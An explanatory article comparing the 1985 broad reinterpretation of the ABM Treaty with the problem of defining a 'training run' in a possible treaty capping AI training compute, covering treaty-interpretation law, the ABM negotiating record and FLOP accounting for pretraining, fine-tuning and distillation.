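# Treaty interpretation disputes: the 1985 reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty and the definition of a frontier AI training run

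## What an interpretation dispute is, and how AI training is measured

A treaty interpretation dispute is a disagreement between the parties to a treaty about what it forbids. A prominent one in arms control concerned the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to limit defences against long-range ballistic missiles. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a reading of the treaty that would allow tests of space-based defences that most people had thought were banned. The Soviet government called such tests a violation. The treaty ended in 2002.

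A similar dispute could arise over artificial intelligence. Legislators in Europe and the United States have tied legal duties to the amount of computation used to train an AI model, and researchers have drafted treaties that would cap it. As of December 2026, no treaty limits AI training. Any treaty that did would need to define where a "training run" begins and ends, and engineers have no single definition.

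In both fields, the parties may agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a treaty permits something. Suppose two states agree to train no model with more than a set amount of computation. One of them takes a finished model, trained with just under that amount, and trains it further in a data centre that the other side's inspectors visit every week. Both governments accept the same figures for the chips, dates, data and arithmetic. But one counts the original and further training as a single run that exceeds the limit, while the other counts them as two runs, each below it. Another inspection would not settle the dispute, because the governments already agree on everything an inspector could see.

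### Hidden breaches, contested readings and pretexts

An accusation of cheating can arise from three different situations. The simplest is a hidden breach: a state knows that the agreement forbids something, does it anyway and conceals it. Verification exists to catch this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that verification for AI might take inspectors who count chips, hardware that reports a chip's location, registries of what each chip has done, and partial re-running of declared work. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that wanted to evade a ban on large training runs to do so covertly, perhaps by spreading one run over many small sites. Their method of "compute accounting" aims to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. This works only if the parties agree on which of the explained hours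 belong to the same run.

With a contested reading, the state acts openly and maintains that the agreement permits the act. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that this is far more common than deliberate violation. Sometimes drafters fail to foresee a case, or they foresee it, cannot agree, and settle on wording that each side can read its own way. Sometimes the technology changes after the text is written. In one of the paper's examples, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade prohibited import quotas, but the Nixon administration was under pressure to reduce imports of Japanese steel. American trade lawyers devised an arrangement under which the Japanese producers "volunteered" to sell less, and the United States imposed no official quota. Everyone knew what had happened, but lawyers could still argue about whether it broke the agreement.

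Nobody can say how common wilful violation of treaties is. Chayes and Chayes admit that the general level of compliance cannot be measured, and they call their view a background assumption. The closest they come to a count is a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty interesting cases in two hundred years of American foreign relations where the government seriously considered whether to keep an inconvenient commitment. The survey covers one country and counts hard choices, not violations, so it is little evidence of how other governments behave.

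The remaining situation is a pretext, in which officials defend a breach with a reading they do not believe. From outside, it looks just like a contested reading, since the act is equally open and the legal brief may be equally long. The difference is what the officials think, and the evidence of that usually stays classified for decades. Officials can also have mixed motives. Chayes and Chayes maintain that governments frequently invoke alternative readings in good faith, but concede that in practice "there is often some of both". They also describe a habit of probing, in which a state goes as near the line as the other side will tolerate. During the 1970s the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while crews modified the silos, despite a promise not to impede verification by deliberate concealment. The two governments eventually dealt with the matter by explicitly banning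 such shelters in their next agreement.

A government that gets the category wrong can do a lot of damage. Chayes and Chayes observe that if a rival builds a weapon that no treaty covers, the response is likely to be limited, whereas the same weapon in breach of a solemn treaty would provoke broad hostility. Under international law, a material breach of a two-party treaty also entitles the other party to suspend or terminate it. A government that mistakes an honest reading for a pretext may therefore abandon a treaty that its rival believed it was keeping. If it mistakes a pretext for an honest reading, it lets the rival keep cheating. Usually no court can settle the question, because international tribunals need the consent of both sides.

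### How lawyers read a treaty

The standard rules of treaty interpretation come from a 1969 agreement, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which entered into force in 1980. Its Articles 31 and 32 set them out. Under Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any agreement that all the parties made in connection with the treaty, such as Agreed Statement D, which is attached to the ABM Treaty and deals with future technologies. The interpreter must also take account of later agreements about the treaty's meaning, later practice that shows the parties agree on it, and other relevant rules of international law. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended it to.

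Article 32 covers the drafting history and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. An interpreter may always use these to confirm a reading, but may use them to determine the reading only where Article 31 leaves the meaning ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

The United States signed the Convention in 1970 and the Senate has not consented to it. That matters less than it might seem. The State Department regards many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states without a treaty, according to ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), a handbook from the American Society of International Law. The conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) treat both articles as custom too. They add some points that bear on later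 disputes:

- Interpretation is a single combined operation, so a lawyer cannot stop at the dictionary.
- A state's silence may amount to acceptance of another's practice when the circumstances call for a reaction.
- The conduct of private actors does not itself count as practice under the treaty, though it may help in assessing what states have done. What an AI company calls a training run would thus not settle what governments meant by one.

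In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice applied these rules to an 1858 treaty that gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate "con objetos de comercio" on part of the San Juan, a river under Nicaraguan sovereignty. Nicaragua read the phrase as "with articles of trade", while Costa Rica, which wanted to carry tourists, read it as "for the purposes of commerce".

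The judges sided with Costa Rica on the phrase. The rest of the sentence made no sense on Nicaragua's reading, and another article of the treaty used "objetos" to mean purposes. An unratified 1857 treaty had used "artículos" where the parties meant goods. Both governments had also written "for the purposes of commerce" in English translations they submitted to an arbitrator in 1887.

The remaining question was the meaning of "commerce", which Nicaragua argued covered only trade in goods in 1858. The judges held that the present meaning governed even if Nicaragua was right about 1858. When parties use a generic term in a treaty of very long or unlimited duration, the ICJ presumes as a general rule that they intended its meaning to evolve. Carrying passengers for a price therefore counted as commerce. The judges rejected Costa Rica's widest reading, under which almost any boat trip would have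 qualified, because it would have left the limiting words with virtually no effect. They also refused to read the clause narrowly just because it limited Nicaragua's sovereignty.

The presumption does not always apply. The same judgment cites older cases in which the court kept to the original meaning, including one about the word "dispute" in an 1836 treaty. A drafter therefore cannot be certain whether a court will keep a word's original meaning.

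New technology raised the same issue in a trade case. When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it made a commitment on "sound recording distribution services". China later argued that this covered only physical products such as discs, not music sent over the internet. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, holding that the terms were generic enough that what they apply to could change over time. Otherwise, it reasoned, identical words could bind two members differently depending on when each had joined. The case is a weaker precedent for inventions that nobody foresaw, because online distribution was already in commercial use before China's commitment took effect.

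"Training" refers to a class of activity, as "commerce" does, so a tribunal could well extend it to methods that did not exist when the parties signed. A government that had relied on the older usage would then feel that the tribunal had changed the rule, even though its rival would see the rule as finally being applied.

### What developers do to a model

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces in response to the text it is given. The model handles text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Training a model means setting or changing its parameters. The terms below cover most of what developers do before and after a model reaches users.

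| Activity | What happens | Do parameters change? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Starting from random parameters, the developer adjusts them over a vast body of text so that the model predicts the next token well | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | Further large-scale general training of a model that has already been through pretraining | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Further training, usually smaller, aimed at particular tasks or behaviour | Yes |
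| Reinforcement learning | The model produces attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely | Yes |
| Distillation | One model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher | The student's do; the teacher's do not |
| Generating synthetic data | A model produces text for later use as training data | No |
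| Inference | A trained model responds to its users | No |

The boundaries between the rows are not sharp. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that pretraining and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. These are all differences of degree, so continued pretraining falls somewhere between the two.

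Distillation overlaps with nearly everything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as the special case of synthetic data in which the generator is a stronger model whose capability the developer wants to transfer. The student can train directly on the teacher's output predictions, meaning the probabilities it assigns to possible tokens, or simply on text that the teacher has produced. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) sets out the second method step by step. The researchers keep the original prompts from a dataset, replace the original answers with the teacher's, and fine-tune the student on the result. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the quantity

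loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token of the answer after seeing the prompt and the tokens before it. This is the standard training objective for a language model. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a person or a machine wrote y. Researchers accordingly use both names for one act: in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025), they fine-tune base models on distillation datasets and call the results distilled models.

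*Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a small model whose training could be counted as one run or several. Its developers pretrained and fine-tuned it on 64 of Google's specialised chips, which they had on loan for 30 days. When the loan expired, they moved to a single Nvidia machine for reinforcement learning. Their data included a few million documents distilled from a mixture of teacher models, among them two versions of GPT-OSS and two Mistral models. An observer could count one run because the process produced one model, two because it used two sets of hardware, or three because it had three stages. A stricter observer might also include some of the teacher models' computation. The developers hid nothing, and all of these counts fit what they disclosed.

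### Counting the arithmetic

Regulators measure the size of training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication or one addition. Two approximations are enough for most purposes:

- training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens
- generating text takes about 2 × parameters × tokens

The 2 arises because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token. Training needs the same forward calculation, plus a backward one to work out how each parameter should change. The backward calculation takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds 4 and brings the total to 6. Both formulas leave out some of the arithmetic for very long texts. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, only that fraction counts. Reinforcement learning involves both formulas, since the model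 first generates attempts and then trains on them.

Pretraining a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²² FLOP. Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion parameters then generates 10 billion tokens of synthetic text, and the smaller model is fine-tuned on them once. The fine-tuning takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰, or 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one per cent of the pretraining compute. Generating the text takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than three times as much as the fine-tuning. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher.

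The main reason to measure computation, when the worry is about what a model can do, is that a model's performance improves predictably with the computation, data and parameters that go into it. These regularities are called scaling laws. Developers can also estimate the computation before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, as a simple if imprecise way to pick out models that deserve closer evaluation, reporting and monitoring. Scher and Thiergart would prefer agreements that restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps through international approval of a safety case for each system, but they find that goal hard to discuss while the science of AI safety is so underdeveloped. They use the size of pretraining instead, which they say is "sometimes"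 a proxy for risk.

Training computation is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on inference can typically reach the same capability with about one-hundredth of the training computation. They also say that fine-tuning mostly leaves general capabilities unchanged but can matter a great deal for narrow tasks. The Vienna rules require a lawyer to consider both a treaty's words and its purpose, and here the two can support different readings. If a model stays below the computation limit but does what the limit was meant to prevent, its government can rely on the number and a rival can rely on the purpose, both in good faith.

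## What the 1972 treaty said about weapons not yet invented

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty to stop each other from building a shield against nuclear missiles. By the late 1960s each could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, and many strategists believed this kept both from starting a war. An effective shield would have weakened that deterrent, and the other side would probably have responded by building more missiles. *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) describes the treaty as ratifying a system of mutual deterrence. The Senate approved the treaty 88 to 2, and it entered into force on 3 October 1972.

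Missile defences at the time consisted of interceptor missiles, their launchers and the radars that guided them, all of which the negotiators could count and measure. The negotiators had far more trouble with defences that nobody had yet built, such as laser weapons.

### The main provisions

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* has sixteen articles. On the day of signing, the heads of the two delegations also initialled a set of agreed statements about its meaning. The later dispute turned on these provisions:

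| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article I | Neither side may deploy a defence of its national territory or "provide a base" for one |
| Article II | An ABM system is "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles", "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars |
| Article III | Neither side may deploy ABM systems except at two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, each with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors |
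| Article IV | The limits in Article III do not apply to development and testing at "current or additionally agreed" test ranges, where each side may have 15 launchers in total |
| Article V | Neither side may develop, test or deploy ABM systems or components that are sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land |
| Article VI | Neither side may give other missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, or test them "in an ABM mode"; new early-warning radars must stand on the edge of the country and face outward |
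| Agreed Statement D | If systems "based on other physical principles" appear, specific limits on them are subject to discussion and agreement |
| Agreed Statement F | Neither side may deploy phased-array radars above a set power, with some exceptions |

In 1974 the two governments cut the permitted sites from two each to one.

Article V bans space-based "ABM systems or components", so whether it bans a missile-defense laser in orbit depends on how Article II defines an ABM system. If the words "currently consisting of" in Article II introduce examples from 1972, any device that shoots down strategic missiles is an ABM system and Article V applies to it. If they introduce a complete list, only Agreed Statement D covers the laser. The Reagan administration adopted the second reading in 1985.

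*Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) includes less formal material alongside the agreed statements. In some passages, one delegation stated a view and the other replied. For example, the American delegation named the existing test ranges as White Sands in New Mexico, Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and a Soviet range near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Soviet delegation replied, without naming Sary Shagan, that the two sides had a common understanding of what test ranges were and that each could identify the other's by its own means. Other passages record only what the United States said, which is much weaker evidence of what both parties meant.

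### Washington decides what it wants

The United States first proposed limits on missile defences in 1967, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. Formal talks began in November 1969, and in May 1971 the American and Soviet governments agreed to negotiate a treaty on missile defences alongside a temporary freeze on offensive missiles. American officials did not have to decide what to do about future technology until after that agreement.

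*The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified records, traces the argument that followed. In July 1971 J. Graham Parsons, the State Department's representative on the delegation, asked Washington for guidance. He admitted that laser weapons sounded like "Buck Rogers", the science-fiction hero, but sympathised with Pentagon colleagues who thought it unwise for a treaty to block new technologies.

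The first decision favoured the Pentagon. The National Security Council's *Further Instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitations Talks at Helsinki (SALT V)* (1971) told the delegation to write an agreement that did not prohibit deploying future systems that worked without interceptors, launchers and radars. The decision was tentative, and the delegation was to take no position if the Soviets raised the subject.

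Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, appealed to President Nixon. In *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, Smith (1971) asked whether the country wanted lasting stability or "just a temporary truce in ABMs" until better ones arrived. One proposal in Washington would have let lasers replace radars but not interceptors. Smith pointed out that the Soviet Union could then have covered its territory with laser sensors while the United States insisted on tight limits on radars.

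At a meeting on 9 August the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed restrictions, while the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, and the arms control agency supported them. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wanted to postpone the decision because future systems would not be an "operational problem" until the 1980s.

Within days Nixon sided with Smith. He told the delegation to seek a ban on deploying any ABM system that used devices other than interceptors, launchers and radars. It was also to seek a ban on developing, testing, producing or deploying systems based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile land vehicles. Research and development on lasers at fixed land sites would remain legal because the administration was interested in them. For the same reason, Nixon forbade "detailed discussion" of future systems, which might have alerted the Soviets to American plans, so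 the delegation had to win agreement on technologies it could not describe in detail.

### The bargain over Agreed Statement D

In September 1971, Smith told the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, that without the definition in Article II, the Americans might believe they had restricted every kind of missile defence and later discover that the treaty covered only the three familiar components.

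The Soviet delegation resisted, and on 30 November one of its members, Aleksandr Shchukin, argued that "prohibiting something unknown" would make the subject of the treaty uncertain and that no serious treaty had ever done it. He proposed a general ban on defending national territory instead, which became part of Article I. The American delegation suspected that this ban was meant to replace the specific limits it had proposed on radars and future systems, and asked for both.

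Ten days later Shchukin gave another reason, asking why the treaty should prohibit new components if they could do the same job better and more cheaply. But he was open to a suggestion from Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, that neither side deploy a new type of system until both governments had agreed.

Parsons and Raymond Garthoff, for the United States, and Oleg Grinevsky and Nikolai Kishilov, for the Soviet Union, put this idea into words. On 20 December Grinevsky noticed that nothing linked the definition of an ABM system to the list of components, and suggested "namely" or "consisting of". Garthoff proposed "currently consisting of" for greater precision. He noted that adding "currently" meant an ABM system's components would not be limited to the familiar ones.

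The next day Garthoff drafted a statement that neither side would deploy new kinds of component "without prior consultations and agreement" in the Standing Consultative Commission. In January Grinevsky and Kishilov accepted that Articles I, II and III would ban future systems, and that the agreement should cover devices such as laser interceptors. Grinevsky hinted that other members of the Soviet delegation, presumably the military ones, did not agree. By 26 January the objections had gone, and Grinevsky announced that the Soviet side accepted the American position "entirely", as long as it appeared in an agreed interpretation and not in the treaty itself.

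Lawyers later argued over two late changes to the statement. On 31 January the Americans conceded that either side could add new devices to a permitted system as "adjuncts", provided that the devices did not "substitute for" interceptors, launchers or radars. On 1 February, in the last hours of drafting, Grinevsky telephoned Garthoff to say that the Soviet delegation would probably accept the text if it included the phrase "based on other physical principles", which became the most disputed phrase in the statement.

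Nobody defined "other physical principles". In March 1987, Nitze reported in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that Americans were still arguing over the word "other". Some took it to mean principles not understood in 1972, while the administration took it to mean principles not used in the components that Article II lists. An interceptor that homes in on infrared radiation would count as "other" only under the administration's reading, because the United States already had a programme to build one in 1972, but existing systems relied on radar guidance.

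The final wording of Agreed Statement D was also less direct than Garthoff's draft, which explicitly barred either side from deploying new components without agreement. The final text first restates the duty not to deploy ABM systems except as Article III allows. It then makes "specific limitations" on new systems subject to discussion under Article XIII, which set up the Commission, and agreement under Article XIV, which governs amendments. The ban on deployment emerges only when the two parts are read together. The statement does not mention development or testing.

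### What the Soviet side had accepted

The American records leave little doubt that both delegations expected the two countries to reach agreement before either deployed a new kind of missile defence. The records are less clear about developing and testing one in space.

Washington certainly wanted Article V to cover this. In March 1972 Nixon sent the delegation new instructions, which the State Department's Office of the Historian published as *National Security Decision Memorandum 158*. The delegation was to make clear to the Soviets that Article V applied to all components not fixed on land, including "other devices capable of substituting" for interceptors, launchers and radars. The instructions also proposed new wording for the article's first paragraph, and the treaty uses it almost exactly. This is good evidence of what the Americans intended, but it does not show what they told the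 Soviets. On 13 April the Soviet delegation confirmed a "general common understanding" about mobile systems, but the American statement it was answering mentioned only launchers and radars.

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records two of the American participants disagreeing about this fifteen years later. John Rhinelander, the delegation's former legal adviser, remembered both sides agreeing that Article V covered current and new technologies. Nitze replied that the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov had said only that it covered "future systems", which could have meant later versions of the old technology. Nitze had found nothing in the record that clearly showed the Soviet side had agreed to confine systems based on other physical principles to fixed sites.

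Rhinelander and Nitze are both imperfect witnesses. Rhinelander had not looked at the documents since the negotiations, and placed the insertion of "currently" in late 1970, a year too early. Nitze had studied the record, but was advising an administration that had already declared the broad interpretation justified. He was blunter still in his March memorandum, writing of the American effort to ban devices that could substitute for the listed components, "in that, we failed". He described Agreed Statement D as a compromise to fill the resulting gap. Burr, a critic of the 1985 reading, concludes that the treaty did ban the development of futuristic systems, except for work on land-based lasers. But the Soviet concessions on new technology that Burr summarizes mainly concern deployment, so the American intention is better documented than Soviet consent to it.

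### Where research ended and development began

Article V prohibits each side from "developing" certain systems, but the treaty does not define the word and never mentions research. During the 1972 ratification hearings, the Nixon administration told the Senate that the ban began when engineers started field testing a prototype or a "breadboard model", a rough assembly of parts built to test whether a design works. Scientists could still study a space-based weapon, design it and test its parts in a laboratory. The Soviet negotiators had implicitly accepted this distinction, but the delegations did not seek a formal agreed definition.

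The ban began at field testing because that was the stage each side could observe. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* explains that neither country could verify what happened behind closed doors. Satellites could photograph a field test in the open but not an experiment inside a building, so a ban on laboratory work would have left each government guessing whether the other was obeying it. The drawback was that either side could legally get quite far with a forbidden weapon before testing it in the field.

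Even when a test was in full view, observers could still disagree about whether the device was an ABM component. Nitze and Rhinelander agreed in 1987 that this was the real issue. Rhinelander's example was the Airborne Optical Adjunct, an American sensor carried on an aircraft. It was labeled an adjunct, which was a permitted category, but Rhinelander thought it was close to being able to substitute for a radar, which would have made it a banned air-based component.

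Article VI raised a similar difficulty about ordinary air-defence missiles, which either side might secretly improve until they could stop strategic missiles. In April 1972 the American delegation listed events that it would treat as testing "in an ABM mode". These included firing a missile at a target that followed the path of a strategic missile, and firing one to an altitude too high for defence against aircraft. The criteria described visible conduct, so nobody had to guess what the designers intended. But they were only an American statement, and the two governments did not agree on interpretations of the phrase until 1978 and 1985.

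### A limit expressed as a number

The negotiators were much more exact about radars. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically and can follow many objects at once, which makes it valuable for missile defence. Large ones also take years to build, so a rival that started building many of them would give early warning of a nationwide system. Agreed Statement F limited them by a quantity called potential:

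potential = mean emitted power in watts × antenna area in square metres

The ceiling was 3 million watt-square metres, so a radar with a mean power of 100,000 watts and an antenna of 30 square metres would be exactly at the limit. Doubling the antenna's area would take it to 6 million, and its owner would need to rely on one of the exceptions.

The two sides bargained hard over the figure. In his instructions of March 1972, Nixon had suggested a ceiling of 1 million for most radars that guarded missile fields. In April the Soviet side proposed a standard for large radars elsewhere, based on the smaller modern radar at each country's own ABM complexes. Garthoff objected that this was imprecise and would be unequal, since the smallest Soviet radar might be larger than the smallest American one. Using a single number for both countries removed that problem.

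They could set such a number because large radars already existed and engineers knew which properties made them useful. They had no comparable knowledge of laser weapons. Nitze said the Americans did not understand what the new technologies might be and so "could not define" the components. By 1987 he was considering the radar limit as a model for thresholds on lasers and other new devices.

But an observer who calculated that a radar was over the 3 million limit still had to work out what it was for, because Agreed Statement F exempted radars for tracking objects in space and for verifying compliance, as well as those that Articles III, IV and VI allowed. The Soviet Union later invoked the space-tracking exception to defend its large radar near Krasnoyarsk.

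### Satellites and the Standing Consultative Commission

Under Article XII, each side was to verify compliance using "national technical means", which meant its own satellites and other intelligence equipment. Neither could interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately conceal activities in ways that impeded verification. According to the Arms Control Association, this was the first treaty to prohibit such interference. The treaty did not require either side to change its existing construction or assembly practices, so work already done indoors could remain indoors.

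Article XIII assigned the Standing Consultative Commission to consider compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The Commission could also discuss unintended interference with satellites, changes in the strategic situation and proposals for amendments. Each government would provide the information it considered necessary to assure the other, but only "on a voluntary basis". The article provided for no vote, outside arbitrator or power to impose a ruling, so the Commission could settle a question only if both governments agreed on the answer.

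The two governments established the Commission in December 1972, and it carried out the treaty's first five-year review in the autumn of 1977. They concluded that the treaty was working well and needed no amendment. But that same year, the Commission took up the question of hybrid systems, which combine traditional components with new technology. Nitze records that the discussion was inconclusive and that the United States decided not to press for an answer.

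## The broad interpretation of 1985 and the case for and against it

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to find out whether the United States could shoot down ballistic missiles. Engineers considered devices including lasers, particle beams and small homing rockets. Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, notes that every version under serious consideration put some parts in space, and that Article V of the ABM Treaty forbids either side to develop or test a space-based ABM system.

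SDI's managers at first planned their experiments to fit the narrow interpretation, but some Defense Department officials doubted that this was necessary. Irish, a law professor at the University of Michigan, traces the new reading to the office of Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense. Another Pentagon official, Philip Kunsberg, told the *Washington Post* he was "astonished by the rather large gap" between the treaty's words and what people took them to mean.

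### October 1985

On 3 October six former secretaries of defense urged both governments to avoid anything that would undermine the treaty. One of them, Melvin Laird, had held the post when Nixon signed the treaty. The next day a group of senior officials under Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, met privately and, by Irish's account, adopted the broad interpretation.

McFarlane made the broad interpretation public on 6 October. He said on NBC's *Meet the Press* that the treaty "approved and authorized" the testing and development of defences involving new physical concepts, and that "only deployment is foreclosed" unless the two sides agreed to it. Harbour writes in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1989) that the statement surprised George Shultz, the secretary of state. The public record does not show whether McFarlane had cleared the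 statement with Reagan.

Paul Nitze was by then advising both Reagan and Shultz. On 7 October, he reminded McFarlane in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* that until the day before, the administration had told Congress and the allies that Article V covered any component that could substitute for an interceptor, launcher or radar, whatever its technology.

Nitze called the legal question "ambiguous" and described two camps of lawyers. Both had to explain Agreed Statement D, which deals with new kinds of system "created in the future". The American and Soviet governments agreed that creating a system could include researching, developing and testing it. One camp thought the rest of the treaty confined this work to fixed sites on land. The other could find no such limit in the treaty's language or its negotiating record.

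He advised leaving the programme unchanged. The traditional reading already allowed the whole $26 billion, five-year plan that the administration had sent to Congress. A new reading might also weaken the American complaint about the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which depended on reading Agreed Statement F in light of the whole treaty. The Soviet defence of the radar relied on the wording of that statement alone, just as the broad interpretation relied on the wording of Agreed Statement D alone.

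Objections came quickly. Gerard Smith, the former chief negotiator, said that the new interpretation would make "a dead letter" of the treaty. Many European members of NATO also opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. Reagan met his advisers on 11 October. Beforehand, McFarlane (1985) told him in *Meeting with the National Security Planning Group* that the new reading "came to light" while officials were exploring the treaty and its record "for the boundaries of our SDI research program". The briefing slides, preserved as the CIA's *National Security Policy Group Meeting* (1985), listed preserving the treaty among the allies' concerns. The State Department's *SDI and Strategic Modernization* says that its editors found no minutes of the meeting. Press reports cited by Irish describe a fierce argument in which Shultz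 hinted at resigning.

Reagan issued his decision that same day in National Security Decision Directive 192, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985). He conceded that the ambiguities "could permit the technical, legal debate to continue", but concluded that neither the treaty's terms nor the negotiating record clearly supported what the US government had been saying about advanced defences. He wrote that those assertions "reflected more our hopes" than what the two sides had agreed, and that the Soviet Union had resisted them at the time. He therefore considered a broader interpretation "fully justified".

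Reagan then declined to use the broad interpretation. SDI would stay within the narrow one for as long as it "receives the support needed", even though this would make the program somewhat slower, more expensive and less technically certain. That made the question of where the legal boundary lay "moot". He also kept the right to reconsider, depending partly on Soviet behaviour, and promised to consult the allies first. Shultz announced the compromise on 14 October.

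It was an odd time to raise the matter, because SDI's director did not expect any decision to go beyond research before about 1991. Irish suggests that the Defense Department was worried that Reagan might agree to reaffirm the narrow interpretation at the Geneva summit that November. The evidence is a leaked letter in which the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged Reagan to reject any such agreement. Perle said that the administration's restraint was temporary. When asked, he agreed that the Soviet Union could now develop and test exotic defences as well.

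### Sofaer's case

The administration's main legal advocate was Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser and a former judge. His textual argument begins with Agreed Statement D. He argued that if the term "ABM system" in Article II already included systems based on other physical principles, Articles III and V would ban deploying them, and Agreed Statement D would have nothing left to prohibit.

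Lawyers generally assume that every provision in a treaty has some effect. Sofaer gave Agreed Statement D an effect by treating the list in Article II as complete, so an ABM system had to counter strategic missiles and consist of the three listed components. On this reading, Agreed Statement D alone governed everything else, and since it restricts only deployment, both sides could develop and test a laser anywhere.

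Others found more support in the drafting. Holmes and Weinrod (1987), in *Weighing the Evidence*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, counted five provisions that restrict only deployment. Elsewhere the negotiators wrote "develop, test, or deploy", so they evidently knew how to ban all three. McConnell (1987), in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, presented the Senate with the findings of a report by Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The staff noted that the second paragraph of Article V restricts launchers that reload rapidly but does not mention lasers, which could fire continuously. They argued that this would have been a glaring gap if the article had covered lasers.

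Sofaer's second argument was that the Soviet Union had never consented to a ban on "other devices" that could do the work of the listed components. The American delegation had proposed an explicit ban, and the Soviet delegation had refused it. Sofaer told Congress that the Americans "failed to obtain the ban they sought" and could never have enforced one against the Soviet Union. He reasoned that because a treaty must bind both sides equally, the United States was free to test a laser in orbit if the Soviet Union was, whatever American officials had believed in 1972.

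Irish gave this case its most useful outside support, because he had no part in the administration and criticized some of its reasoning. He objected that Sofaer had to read an "and" into Article II that is not there. He favoured the narrow interpretation when he considered the articles alone, since a treaty of unlimited duration meant to end an arms race could hardly exclude new weapons, but Agreed Statement D changed his mind. He also argued that if the two delegations had understood the statement differently, each government was bound only by the minimum that both had accepted, a ban on deployment. He concluded that the broad interpretation was "the more plausible" one, but only on the public record, because the negotiating documents were still secret.

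### The replies from the text

Sofaer's leading critics were three veterans of the 1972 delegation (Smith, Rhinelander and Garthoff) and Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who became chairman of the Armed Services Committee. Nunn was conservative on defence and an unlikely opponent of the Pentagon. He worked from the negotiating record. *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986) describes how senators spent many months getting that record from a reluctant administration.

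They began with the word "currently". Rhinelander pointed out that the word would be unnecessary if the list of components were complete. Harbour adds that the comma before "currently consisting of" marks the phrase as extra information about ABM systems, as in "Tom ate the pies, throwing away their crusts". Without the comma, "throwing away their crusts" would describe the pies instead of Tom.

Irish found Rhinelander's explanation hard to believe because leaving the list out would have covered new technology more clearly. The declassified drafting history removes much of this objection, since the Soviet side wanted a list and the Americans added "currently" to keep the list open to new technology. But the Republican staff maintained that the Soviet delegation accepted the word only after being assured that the treaty would deal with future systems outside Article II.

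The wording of Agreed Statement D is stronger evidence against Sofaer's reading. It refers to "ABM systems based on other physical principles", which would be a contradiction if an ABM system had to consist of the old components. It also opens with its purpose, which is to ensure that both sides keep the obligation in Article III not to deploy ABM systems. A laser defence could hardly threaten that obligation unless Article III already applied to lasers.

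The critics still had to explain why the negotiators wrote a statement that repeated an existing ban. Garthoff replied that the treaty contains other redundancies, that Sofaer's version has some as well, and that no rule forbids them. His answer is fair, since negotiators do repeat themselves, but it is incomplete. They are especially likely to do so when one side has resisted a point and the other wants it in writing, so the repetition is also a sign of the disagreement on which Sofaer relied.

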